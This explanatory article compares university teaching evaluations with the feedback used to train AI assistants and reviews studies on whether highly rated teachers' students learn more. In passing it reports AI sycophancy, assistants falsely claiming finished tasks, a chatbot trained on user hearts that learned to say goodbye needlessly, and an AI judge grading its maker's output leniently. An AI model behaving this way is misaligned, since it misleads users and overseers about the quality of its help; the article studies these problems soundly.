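# Teaching Evaluations, Lenient Grading and the Case for Judging AI Help by Its Later Results

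## What do ratings of teachers and of AI assistants have in common?

A teaching evaluation is a questionnaire on which students rate a course or its teacher, usually before the course ends. Universities use the results when they decide whom to promote, although several studies have found that the best-rated teachers are not those whose students do best in later courses. AI companies collect similar ratings. People, and sometimes other AI models, rate an assistant's answers soon after reading them, and the companies train the assistant to give more answers like those that scored well. These ratings may not show whether an answer helped the user, just as students' ratings can fail to show how much they learned. Some researchers have therefore proposed judging AI advice by what happens after people follow it.

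### What students fill in and what universities do with it

SERC (2025), an education centre at Carleton College in Minnesota, compared teaching evaluations at twelve American institutions. All of them ran an end-of-semester survey of 7 to 34 questions. Some questions asked about teaching methods, course structure, materials and the help available outside class. Others asked students things like how many hours they worked, how much they thought they had learned and what grade they expected. About a third of the institutions also offered a mid-semester survey on request. None of the twelve was happy with its questions, and ten gave staff no guidance on how to interpret the answers.

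Twelve institutions is a small sample, but an older and much larger survey found a similar pattern. In 2010, J. Elizabeth Miller and Peter Seldin, writing for the American Association of University Professors, asked the deans of about 400 liberal arts colleges how they judged teaching. Student ratings were the most common source of information, and 94.2% of the colleges always used them, up from 88.1% ten years earlier. Only 7.2% always followed students over the long term, and 2.2% always looked at students' exam results. Jeffrey Buller, a dean at Florida Atlantic University, complained to Inside Higher Ed that the survey itself focused too much on "input metrics", meaning how well people think a teacher teaches, and too little on "output metrics" such as students' success.

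Student ratings can decide teachers' careers. According to the psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe's *Excellence or ease* (2019), American deans and department heads treat them as objective information when they award tenure and merit pay. British universities do this less, though the national Teaching Excellence Framework counts student satisfaction among its indicators of quality. Under Elon University's *Uses of the Data*, the results go into a teacher's personnel file and count towards tenure and promotion. Auburn University, however, tells its departments to avoid questions about a teacher's overall effectiveness, because the answers have poor reliability and validity, and bars such questions from promotion decisions.

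### How a company trains an assistant on judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good example answers. The next step relies on comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. A training set contains many such choices.

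Nobody can read and rate every answer that a model produces during training. The company therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the judges would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives cost as the main reason: the reward model stands in for people, who need to supply fresh judgements only now and then. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for each answer instead of text. The standard way to fit it assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

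P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a judge chooses. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the judges' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer would not change the predicted choices.

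The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and an assistant that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without giving better answers. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the judgements steer the result in both methods.

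Users can also judge an AI assistant's reply with a single click. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the reward signals for a ChatGPT update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart.

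The judge does not have to be a user. Anthropic uses crowd workers to select the answers they prefer, according to the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Another AI model can also do the judging. Companies also train on material that no reader has rated. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that current training often includes examples generated from a written specification or "constitution" of how the model should behave, though human feedback remains central. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program, an automatic test can supply the reward. OpenAI combines signals of whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published specification and liked by users. The whole sequence, from collecting judgements to training on them, is called the feedback pipeline. The less weight users' ratings carry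 in this pipeline, the less a fault in them affects the finished assistant.

### The structure they share

An end-of-course questionnaire and a thumbs-up for an AI assistant are both immediate ratings, which people give before they know the consequences of the teaching or help. The teacher or assistant can also influence the person giving the rating.

Teachers can raise their ratings most directly through grades. Grade leniency means giving higher grades than other teachers would for the same work. Since students often know roughly what grade they will get when they fill in the questionnaire, a lenient teacher may get better ratings without teaching more. One dean told Miller and Seldin, "If you give high grades, students will reward you with high ratings." Higher Ed Dive reported on a later AAUP survey of some 9,000 faculty, in which teachers on temporary contracts described pressure to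 pass students who deserved to fail, in the hope of better evaluations. Such teachers were a minority of the respondents, as the AAUP pointed out, so the survey is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how common it is.

An AI assistant doesn't grade its users, but it writes everything they judge. The proposed counterparts to lenient grading are agreement, praise, reassurance and overstated success, such as saying a program works when it does not. The first two are usually called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Overstated success is common enough that Anthropic tests for false claims to have finished a task, and it found them less often in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models.

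The comparison is imperfect because an undeserved A benefits the student, who keeps it on the transcript and may never regret giving the teacher a high rating. A user who is told that a broken program works gains nothing, and would probably take back the thumbs-up after running it. Waiting could therefore change the user's rating, but judging the teacher may require measuring the student's performance instead of relying on the student's opinion.

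A delayed outcome signal is a measure of help taken after the person has acted on it or has had to manage without it. In teaching, the usual example is the grade in a follow-on course, which builds on the earlier one. To find out how much a calculus teacher taught, a researcher looks at how the students do in the next calculus course, under a different teacher. Stroebe credits the idea to Valen Johnson's 2003 book on grade inflation. For an AI assistant that recommends products, the equivalent is whether the purchase met the buyer's need. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training chatbots that give advice, also distinguishes "satisfaction on the spot" from whether the decision turned out to suit the person who made it.

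Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But people return to a product for many reasons besides its usefulness, so a later measurement like this one doesn't necessarily show whether the chatbot helped them.

### Noise, bias, and bias that grows under optimisation

Ratings fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure can be useless against another.

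Random noise is chance variation that pushes a rating up as often as down, as when a student is tired or a rater misreads an answer. It averages out as ratings accumulate, but that can take a great many ratings. Han and colleagues compared versions of their chatbot on about a million prompts each. The original version received roughly 1,000 hearts, and a version trained mildly to earn them received roughly 1,100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 7 extra hearts to about 187, so a million prompts per version were barely enough to show a difference. Universities work with far smaller numbers, and online questionnaires have reduced them further. Faculty in the AAUP survey put response rates at 20 to 40% for online questionnaires, compared with 80% or more for other forms. Some disagreement between raters isn't noise, because people want different things from an answer,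 and averaging hides those differences without resolving them.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that always pushes in the same direction. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model that Han and colleagues trained on a million examples sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. AI judges have biases too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when testers tell it that Claude wrote them. Because only the gaps between scores matter, a bias does harm when it favours a trait in which answers differ, such as cheerfulness, but not when it raises every score equally. People can correct for a trait they can measure, and Stroebe recommends that universities adjust their teaching ratings statistically for expected grades and workload.

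That correction assumes that people go on behaving as before. Once a rating becomes a target, people who want a high score have a reason to do more of whatever the rating wrongly favours, and the bias grows. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, and it requires no bad intent. If a university corrected ratings only for grades, teachers could still raise them by cutting the workload. Stroebe points out that this can happen almost by accident, when a teacher decides to show more films in class. Training an AI model can also lead to gaming without any motive, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. It can happen much faster, too. A teacher might revise a course once a year in response to ratings, while Han and colleagues adjusted their model about 10,000 times in a day or two.

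Their experiment shows the growth step by step. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
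| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have received a heart. Training on hearts therefore rewarded saying goodbye, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

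The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the extra hearts did not reflect more help. It is harder to say how far hearts and help diverged, because the drop in the helpfulness score has a second possible cause. Han and colleagues point out that a training run has a limited budget, so training for hearts leaves less of it for helpfulness. They also found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. The needless goodbyes are clearer evidence of gaming than the drop in the score.

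Collecting more hearts would not have fixed this, because the new data would have had the same quirk. Han and colleagues limited it by trying several weights and choosing a milder one. They also suggest, but did not test, counting hearts only for answers that already score high on helpfulness. That might well stop the goodbyes. But the helpfulness score comes from paid raters who compared answers as they read them, so it is also an immediate rating, and an answer could score well on both measures and still turn out to be bad advice.

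## Do highly rated teachers' students learn more?

Researchers have usually studied this question in large courses taught in several sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same outline and final exam. Students rate their teacher shortly before the exam, and the researcher checks whether the sections that give higher ratings also get higher scores. Ideally, students are assigned to sections at random, so that no teacher starts with a stronger class. Universities seldom allow this, so some researchers adjust the exam scores for what students could already do.

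In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 of these comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and exam results. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Cohen concluded that students are good judges of how much a teacher has taught them. Later reviewers and writers of self-help books for new lecturers accepted this. But Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017) reanalyzed Cohen's data in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and found that very small studies had inflated the result.

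### Why small studies found more than large ones

The sample size in these comparisons is the number of sections, not the number of students. A course with 150 students in five sections provides only five pairs of numbers, which can easily show a strong correlation by chance. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology had five sections each, and one found a correlation of 0.90 while the other found −0.80. More than a third of Cohen's comparisons had ten sections or fewer.

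Luck of this kind would mostly cancel out if researchers published every result. But journals prefer statistically significant results, meaning ones that chance alone would rarely produce, and a small study needs a very large correlation to get one. To pass the usual 5% test, the correlation must reach about 0.88 with five sections, 0.63 with ten, 0.36 with 30 and 0.20 with 100. If the true correlation is 0.2, most researchers with ten sections will get a result that fails the test and may never publish it, while one who happens to find 0.7 will probably publish. The small studies in print therefore tend to exaggerate the correlation, and Cohen's average gave a study with five sections as much weight as one with 75.

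Uttl and colleagues plotted each correlation against the number of sections behind it and found that larger studies had smaller correlations. Studies with at least 30 sections averaged 0.27, the same as the statistical estimate for a study of unlimited size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so ratings account for about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections, compared with the 18% that Cohen's figure implied.

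Two other reviews held up less well when only their larger studies were counted. In 1989 Feldman had reported a correlation of 0.57 between exam results and students' ratings of how well the teacher prepared and organised the course, but it was only 0.11 in the studies with at least 30 sections. Clayson's 2009 review had an unweighted average correlation of 0.33, which fell to −0.02 in the larger studies. Uttl and colleagues then ran their own search for every study of this type and found no significant correlation overall.

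Nobody can count the unpublished studies, so publication bias remains an inference from the pattern. Large studies may also differ from small ones in other ways. For instance, five of the seven largest comparisons that Uttl and colleagues used come from economics courses. The 0.27 in Cohen's data is still above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Ratings may well carry a little information about exam results, but much less than universities long assumed.

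### What happens in the next course

An exam in the same course is a limited test of learning. Teachers often know what it will cover and can drill their students for it, and students can pass it and forget the material by the following term. How students do in a follow-on course gives a better idea of what they retained. But students usually choose their teachers and their later courses, so a popular teacher may attract people who would have done well with anyone.

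Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, where students have no such choice. Their data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The registrar assigns students to sections at random, apart from spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. Everyone must also take a long list of required courses, so even a humanities major who had a terrible calculus teacher still has to take the second calculus course, physics and several engineering courses.

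Every section of the academy's introductory calculus course also uses the same syllabus and exams. The teachers divide the marking by question, so one marks question 1 for all the students, another marks question 2, and so on. They set no quizzes of their own and give no marks for participation. A generous teacher therefore has almost no way to raise the grades of their own class.

Carrell and West checked that the lottery worked by comparing the real sections with thousands of simulated random ones. Out of 80 tests, one type of check flagged one case and another flagged three, about what chance would produce. They then estimated each calculus teacher's value added, the part of students' results that they attributed to the teacher after allowing for the students' ability. They made one estimate from scores in calculus and another from the same students' scores in later courses that required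 calculus.

Calculus teachers had a small effect on scores in both calculus and later courses. Having a calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average raised a student's calculus score by about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 0.6% of the points in the course. (The standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and about two-thirds of students typically score within one standard deviation of the average.) The effect on scores in later courses was also about 0.05 standard deviations. As a check, Carrell and West tested whether the later teachers appeared to affect the calculus scores that students had already earned. They found no effect, which is reassuring because those teachers couldn't have influenced the earlier scores.

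These effects are so small that, on Carrell and West's figures, even a perfect measure of a teacher's skill would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the average calculus score of one class of 20. Differences between students and chance differences between classes would hide most of the teacher's effect. The near-zero correlations in the large earlier studies are therefore weaker evidence against ratings than they look. A correlation as high as 0.43 would also be hard to explain by teaching skill alone at a place like the academy.

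Carrell and West compared teachers' value added with their average ratings over their careers. The better-rated teachers' students did better in calculus and worse afterwards. Carrell and West also ranked the teachers by their ratings for helping students learn, by calculus results and by later results. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The teacher who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

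Another question on the form asked students how much they had learned. A one-point higher average on it went with calculus value added that was 0.59 standard deviations higher, measured across teachers, but later value added that was 0.47 standard deviations lower. All six questions that Carrell and West report showed this pattern. The six positive results were significant at the 5% level, as were three of the six negative ones. The other three were significant only at the 10% level.

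### How strong is the negative result?

The study reports a rank correlation of −0.68 between teachers' estimated effects on their students' calculus scores and on those students' later results. This figure treats each teacher's estimated effect as if it were known, but the effects are small and the estimates are noisy. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the teachers who did most for calculus scores harmed their students' later results.

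Carrell and West also estimated directly how the two effects vary together. They split a calculus teacher's effect on later courses into two parts:

λ₂ = ρλ₁ + φ

Here λ₁ is the teacher's effect on calculus scores and λ₂ is the same teacher's effect on later scores. The fraction ρ (rho) is how much of the calculus gain carries over, and φ (phi) is anything students gained that the calculus exam missed, such as a better grasp of the concepts. Dividing the covariance of the two effects by the variance of the first gives ρ:

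ρ = −0.0004 / 0.0028 ≈ −0.14

If students had kept all of the gains their calculus teachers produced, ρ would be 1. Carrell and West cite research on American schools that found about 20% of a teacher's effect lasted into the following year. At the academy, the best estimate is that none of it lasted.

The estimated covariance of −0.0004 is very uncertain, though. It was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Given the estimated size of the two effects, perfect correlations would give covariances of only about ±0.0026, so the interval includes every possible correlation. The central estimate implies a correlation of about −0.15, much weaker than −0.68. The comparisons with ratings use the same noisy estimates of individual teachers.

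The negative result also comes from one subject. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper covered a wider range of required courses and found that the effects varied a good deal between subjects. Across all of them, ratings predicted results in the current course well but were only "poor predictors" of results in later ones. The academy's data are therefore good evidence that high ratings don't identify the teachers whose students do best later, but weaker evidence that highly rated teachers' students do worse.

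### A second lottery, in Milan

A similar result from a civilian university makes it less likely that the Air Force finding is peculiar to military life. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, studied Bocconi, a private university in Milan that teaches mainly economics, management and law. They used the students who entered in 1998 because Bocconi randomly assigned those students to classes separately for each compulsory course. In later years, students stayed with the same classmates for a whole year, which made it impossible to separate one teacher's effect from another's.

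All the teachers of a course followed the same syllabus, and students in the same degree programme sat the same exam. Unlike at the Air Force Academy, teachers marked their own classes' papers, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies between teachers. High grades could come from good teaching or from generous marking. Braga and colleagues therefore measured a teacher's effectiveness by how the students did in later courses, where a new lottery had given them other teachers.

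Braga and colleagues found that teachers received better ratings when their students got high grades in the teacher's own exam, but worse ratings when their students did better later. In the published article, the gap between the best and worst teacher in a course was about 23% of a standard deviation in later grades, or about 3% of the average grade. A 2011 draft had put it at 43% of a standard deviation. Using data on graduates' pay, they estimated that the 23% gap was worth about 1.4% of a graduate's starting wage, or 14 euros a month.

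### Why students might mark down a good teacher

Carrell and West could only guess at the reasons for their result. Teachers at the academy see the exam in advance, so some may teach closely to it while others spend time on ideas that help students in later courses. Differences by experience fit this explanation. Teachers with more than three years' experience had value added 0.79 standard deviations lower than newer colleagues in calculus, but 0.66 higher in later courses. Students who have learned to expect drilling may also study less well when a later teacher doesn't provide it.

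Carrell and West also offer a more cynical explanation. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. If so, their later results would make the first teacher look good even though that teacher had taught them less, because a grade in a follow-on course reflects effort as well as knowledge. Generous marking can't explain the calculus results, but researchers later studied it at the US Naval Academy.

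Braga and colleagues built a simple model in which students rate a course higher for good grades and useful knowledge, and lower for the effort it took. In the model, good teachers give students knowledge that helps them later but also make them work hard, and the work is a greater burden for weaker students.

For example, suppose a demanding teacher gives every student a benefit worth 10 points for four hours' work a week, and an easy-going teacher gives 7 points for two hours. A strong student counts each hour of work as a loss of one point. The demanding teacher's course is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 points to that student and the easy-going teacher's 7 − 2 = 5, so the strong student prefers the demanding teacher. A weaker student counts each hour as a loss of two points, which makes the demanding teacher's course worth 10 − 8 = 2 points and the easy-going teacher's 7 − 4 = 3. This student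 rates the easy-going teacher higher despite learning more from the demanding one. Both students accurately report how the course worked out for them, but the university wants to know how much they learned.

If this explanation is right, ratings should be more accurate in classes with many strong students. Braga and colleagues found this pattern when they used scores on Bocconi's admission test to identify such students. Grades were also more spread out in the classes of the most effective teachers, which fits the researchers' model of learning.

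The researchers also found that students rated their teachers lower on cold and rainy days. The form asked about the whole course, and students filled it in before the lecture started, so poor teaching on a wet day can't have been the cause. The ratings evidently reflected how students felt at that moment. This supports the idea that people rate their own experience, but it doesn't show that effort makes the experience worse, because rain could lower the ratings even if students didn't mind hard work.

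### Where good results lasted

The best evidence that short-term and long-term results can go together comes from the University of Phoenix, a large American for-profit university. *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education* (De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange, 2019) followed 339,844 students in a compulsory algebra course and the course after it. The students were 35 years old on average, and nearly all of their 2,243 teachers worked part-time. Each course lasted five weeks.

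Teachers made much more difference here than at the Air Force Academy. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised grades by 0.30 standard deviations in the first course and 0.20 in the next. The two effects had a correlation of about 0.60, so the teachers who raised their students' current grades most generally raised their next grades most too. For a smaller group of 94,745 students, De Vlieger and colleagues also had final exam scores, which are harder for teachers to influence than grades. The correlation was similar, at about 0.61.

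The university asks students to rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely they would be to recommend the teacher, and counts 8 or more as good. These ratings were related to grades, but hardly at all to exam scores.

| Course and measure | Ratings and current results | Ratings and later results | Current and later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force calculus, course scores | 0.36 | −0.31 | −0.68 |
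| Phoenix algebra, grades | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Phoenix algebra, exam scores | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.61 |

The Air Force figures are rank correlations between estimates for individual teachers, while the Phoenix figures come from a model that allows for noise in those estimates, so their signs are easier to compare than their sizes. The two studies disagree on whether good early results last. They are closer on whether ratings identify the teachers whose students learn most, because ratings at Phoenix were almost unrelated to later exam scores.

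In *Measuring Up*, a shorter account of the same research in Education Next, De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange write that ratings are "not significantly correlated" with later performance. That is too strong for later grades. The correlation between those grades and ratings is 0.24, more than five times its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance.

But current and later grades may rise together for reasons other than learning. In the in-person classes, 81% of students had the same teacher for both courses, and a teacher who marks generously in the first course will probably do so in the second. That alone would produce a correlation. De Vlieger and colleagues therefore looked separately at in-person classes in which no student kept the same teacher. There, the correlation between current and later grades fell to 0.14, which was not clearly different from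 zero, while the correlation for exam scores was still 0.55. The lasting effect on exam scores is therefore more convincing than the one on grades, although this check covered only 351 teachers.

The exam scores are also imperfect. Only about 11% clearly came from the university's common computer-marked test. Most of the rest came from a single final exam that was probably the same test, but teachers were free to change it. Where a score was missing, De Vlieger and colleagues assumed that the student would have done about as badly as the bottom tenth of the class, and they got similar results with other assumptions. Only 37% of students rated their teacher, so the ratings may leave out many who were bored or had given up. This makes the ratings a less reliable measure of what all the students thought, but it doesn't excuse their failings as a guide to teaching, because these are the ratings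 the university uses.

Online classes are a cleaner test because the university gave students their teacher's name only two or three days before the course began, so allocation was close to random. Fewer than 1% of online students had the same teacher twice. In these classes, ratings had a sizeable correlation with current exam scores, at 0.52, which is the strongest result in favour of ratings in the Phoenix data. But online teachers differed so little in their effect on the next exam that De Vlieger and colleagues couldn't estimate its link with ratings at all precisely. They got −0.61, with a standard error of 0.44.

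The Phoenix and Air Force Academy results may differ partly because the two studies measured later learning in different ways. Phoenix students usually started the second algebra course about a week after finishing the first, and the material was closely related, so whatever a teacher had drilled into them was still fresh. At the academy, the later courses included aeronautics and electrical engineering. A method that helps someone solve quadratic equations a few weeks later may not help them understand how a wing works. The two studies also cover very different students, and the Phoenix teachers varied more, which makes any relationship easier to detect.

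### Other evidence in favour of ratings

Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos (2009) found more favourable evidence for ratings in large first-year courses at the University of Toronto. According to De Vlieger and colleagues' summary, students' opinions of a teacher predicted academic performance much better than the teacher's rank did. This is useful for a university that would otherwise judge teachers by their job titles, but rank predicted very little, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings predict much. Teachers made only a modest difference, with a one standard deviation increase in teacher quality raising course grades by no more than 0.08 standard deviations.

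Toronto students chose their courses and teachers. As Braga and colleagues point out, strong students may have picked the best teachers, and the study can't fully separate that from the effect of the teaching. The same objection applies to many older studies that used a common exam. Bocconi and the Air Force Academy assigned students to classes by lottery, so their results are better evidence of the effect of teaching, though they cover fewer kinds of university.

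School pupils may be better judges, or may have had better questions to answer. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded, surveyed pupils in American schools about what happened in their classrooms, such as whether the teacher explained things clearly and kept the class working. Its researchers found that teachers who received more favourable answers tended to have pupils who made larger gains on tests. Answers from one of a teacher's classes could also help to predict the gains in another.

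That finding fairly challenges the idea that students can't recognise good teaching. It suggests that asking about something the teacher does may be more useful than asking how much a student liked the course. However, the project collected the answers for research, so teachers had little reason to seek their pupils' approval. University ratings that decide promotions give teachers a stronger reason to please. The project also compared the answers with test gains over a school year, not with results in a later course. At the Air Force Academy, higher ratings for clear, well-organised instruction went with better results in calculus but worse results in later courses, as did higher ratings on the other questions.

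### When later results disagree with each other

Students might want more from a course than good grades in later courses. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari matched Bocconi's records with Italian tax data to study students' later earnings. Teachers who improved their students' academic results also tended to improve their earnings, but the relationship was only mild. The teachers who most improved their best students' grades did not always raise those students' pay the most, and this mismatch was greatest for the least able students.

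In the Phoenix data, too, De Vlieger and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well algebra teachers raised exam scores and how well they kept students going on to the next course. Each standard deviation of teacher quality made students about 5 percentage points more likely to go on. For a student who has put off compulsory algebra for years, a teacher who keeps them enrolled may matter more than one who adds a few marks.

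Ratings may predict some of these outcomes better than others. According to Carrell and West, Hoffmann and Oreopoulos found that teachers' ratings were related to whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. A teacher students enjoy could plausibly keep them interested in a subject without improving their next exam result. A university that ranked its teachers by later results would therefore have to decide which results to use, and each choice would favour different teachers.

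## Is lenient grading the reason?

Lenient teachers who earn high ratings with undeserved grades and leave their students unprepared cannot explain the Air Force Academy result. Teachers there shared the exam marking, so none could be generous to their own class. In *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, Stroebe (2016) calls leniency the most plausible reason why highly rated teachers' students do worse later, but concedes that the grading at the academy and at Bocconi seems to prevent it. That concession may go too far for Bocconi, because teachers there marked their own classes' papers.

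Most university teachers set and mark their own students' work, so leniency could still explain a good deal elsewhere. To do so, it would have to raise ratings and either harm students' learning or leave it unchanged. Researchers have mostly tested its effects on ratings and on learning separately.

### Why high grades and high ratings go together

Courses with higher grades tend to get higher ratings. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, found this at the University of Washington, where they surveyed at least 200 courses in each of several terms. The link averaged 0.45, on the same scale as a correlation. They considered five explanations for the link.

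Good teaching could raise both grades and ratings, because students who learn more earn better grades and appreciate the teacher. Both could also be higher when students are keen on the subject or on studying in general. Or the grades could influence the ratings. People like those who praise them, and a high grade is a form of praise, so students may reward a lenient teacher with better ratings. They may also take credit for a good grade and blame the teacher for a bad one.

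Greenwald and Gillmore looked for patterns that would distinguish these explanations. Within a single class, students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings, although they all had the same teacher. Ratings also correlated more strongly with how a student's expected grade compared with their usual grades than with the expected grade itself. That is hard to explain by general keenness, since a student who is always keen should usually get good grades.

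The oddest pattern came from 66 courses in which students also rated the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of the teacher's voice and the classroom's equipment. Within a class, students who expected higher grades rated all three more favourably. Better students may have rated the handwriting and voice higher because they sat nearer the front, but that wouldn't explain their higher ratings of the equipment.

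Finally, students reported doing less work in courses where they expected higher grades. If high grades came from keen students or inspiring teachers, we would expect students to work at least as hard in those courses. Greenwald and Gillmore argue that strict graders make students work hard to avoid a very low grade.

They did not follow students into later courses, but the explanations have different implications there.

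| Explanation | Patterns it fits, out of four | What it implies for highly rated teachers' students in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Good teaching raises both | 0 | They do better |
| Generally keen students produce both | 1 | They do better, but not if a lottery assigns students to teachers |
| Students keen on the subject produce both | 2 | The same, unless the teacher inspired the interest |
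| Students take credit for good grades and blame teachers for bad ones | 3 | No clear difference |
| Students reward lenient grading | 4 | They do no better, and do worse if leniency made them work less |

Lenient grading fits all four patterns, but this is less decisive than it looks because three of them rest at least partly on differences between students in the same class, while universities use ratings to compare teachers. Marsh and Roche, two defenders of ratings, made this objection at the time. They also pointed out that an expected grade is not a measure of leniency. Greenwald and Gillmore replied that a questionnaire probably can't measure leniency directly, and that experiments would be the best way to study it.

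The workload pattern does come from comparing courses, and only leniency readily explains it. But subjects differ too, and a physics course may involve more work and lower grades than a film course no matter who teaches it.

### Changing the grades

Stroebe reviews several experiments from the 1970s, before most psychology departments had ethics boards. In 1972 Holmes gave some students who had earned and expected an A or B a grade one step lower. Those students rated the teacher significantly lower on 5 of 19 questions.

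In 1979 Vasta and Sarmiento applied generous grade boundaries to one large psychology class and strict ones to another. The two classes had similar test marks, but the leniently graded class gave better ratings on 16 of 18 questions about the course and 24 of 32 about the teacher. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided count if the answers were independent, but they probably weren't, because a class that happened to like its teacher would give better ratings on nearly every question.

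A policy change at Wellesley, a small women's college near Boston, provided a much larger test. From autumn 2004, average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students were not supposed to exceed a B+ (3.33 on a scale where an A is 4). Economics and most science departments already graded below this limit. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared them with the departments that had to lower their grades. Subtracting the change in the departments already below the limit from the change in the others removes the effect of anything that affected the whole college.

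Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others. The chance of getting a straight A there fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29% before the policy. Ratings also fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, from an average of 3.41. The share of students who strongly recommended their teacher fell by 5 percentage points from about 61%, while the share who did not recommend the teacher rose from about 5% to just over 7%.

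This is good evidence that grades affect ratings, because it is hard to see why teaching in French and sociology should have got worse just when the cap was introduced. Nearly every student filled in the form, since the college made them wait for their grades if they didn't. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19%, so the mix of students may have changed, but Butcher and colleagues found no significant change in the test scores students had entered college with. Some students may have given teachers lower ratings because they were annoyed by the policy itself, in which case an individual teacher's leniency would affect ratings less than these figures suggest. The study did not measure how much students learned.

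### Lenient teachers at the Naval Academy

To find out whether leniency harms learning, researchers need to separate how leniently a teacher grades from how well they teach. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) could do this in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* because students at the US Naval Academy receive both a common exam grade and a course grade that depends on their own teacher. The study used records of 23,023 students and 686 teachers from 1997 to 2017.

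Students at the academy must take pairs of courses in calculus, chemistry, physics, English and the social sciences. The registrar assigns first-semester students to teachers and doesn't let them switch. In the second semester students can rank timetables, but they can't see who teaches each class. Insler and colleagues checked whether classes in six second-semester courses looked like random draws from everyone taking the course. They made 882 comparisons with each of two statistical tests. One test flagged 2 comparisons and the other flagged 21, fewer than the 44 or so per test expected by chance.

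In calculus, chemistry and physics, a coordinator writes the final exam and a committee marks it. The exam usually counts for 30% of the course grade, and the teacher has some control over the rest. Insler and colleagues estimated each teacher's effect on exam grades and on course grades, after allowing for things like students' school records and test scores. They then put both effects into an equation for the student's grade in the follow-on course:

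later grade = αE + βC + other factors

E and C are the first-course teacher's effects on exam grades and course grades, both measured in standard deviations across teachers. Suppose two calculus classes do equally well on the common exam, but one teacher's course grades average a B+ and the other's a B−. E is the same for both teachers, but C is higher for the B+ teacher. If β is negative, the B+ teacher's students do worse in the next course.

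| Courses and method | Effect of higher exam results (α) | Effect of higher course grades (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and maths only, without controls for the student | +0.038 | −0.019 |
| Science and maths only, with controls | +0.029 | −0.058 |
| Science and maths, in a joint estimate with other subjects, with controls | +0.032 | −0.078 |
| History and politics, in the same joint estimate, with controls | +0.025 | −0.141 |

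The figures are grade points in the next course, where the standard deviation of grades was 0.95. Insler and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where the estimated harm from a softer grader is about 0.08 points in science and maths and 0.14 in other subjects. Students of teachers who raised exam results did slightly better later, although in history and politics that benefit was significant only at the 10% level.

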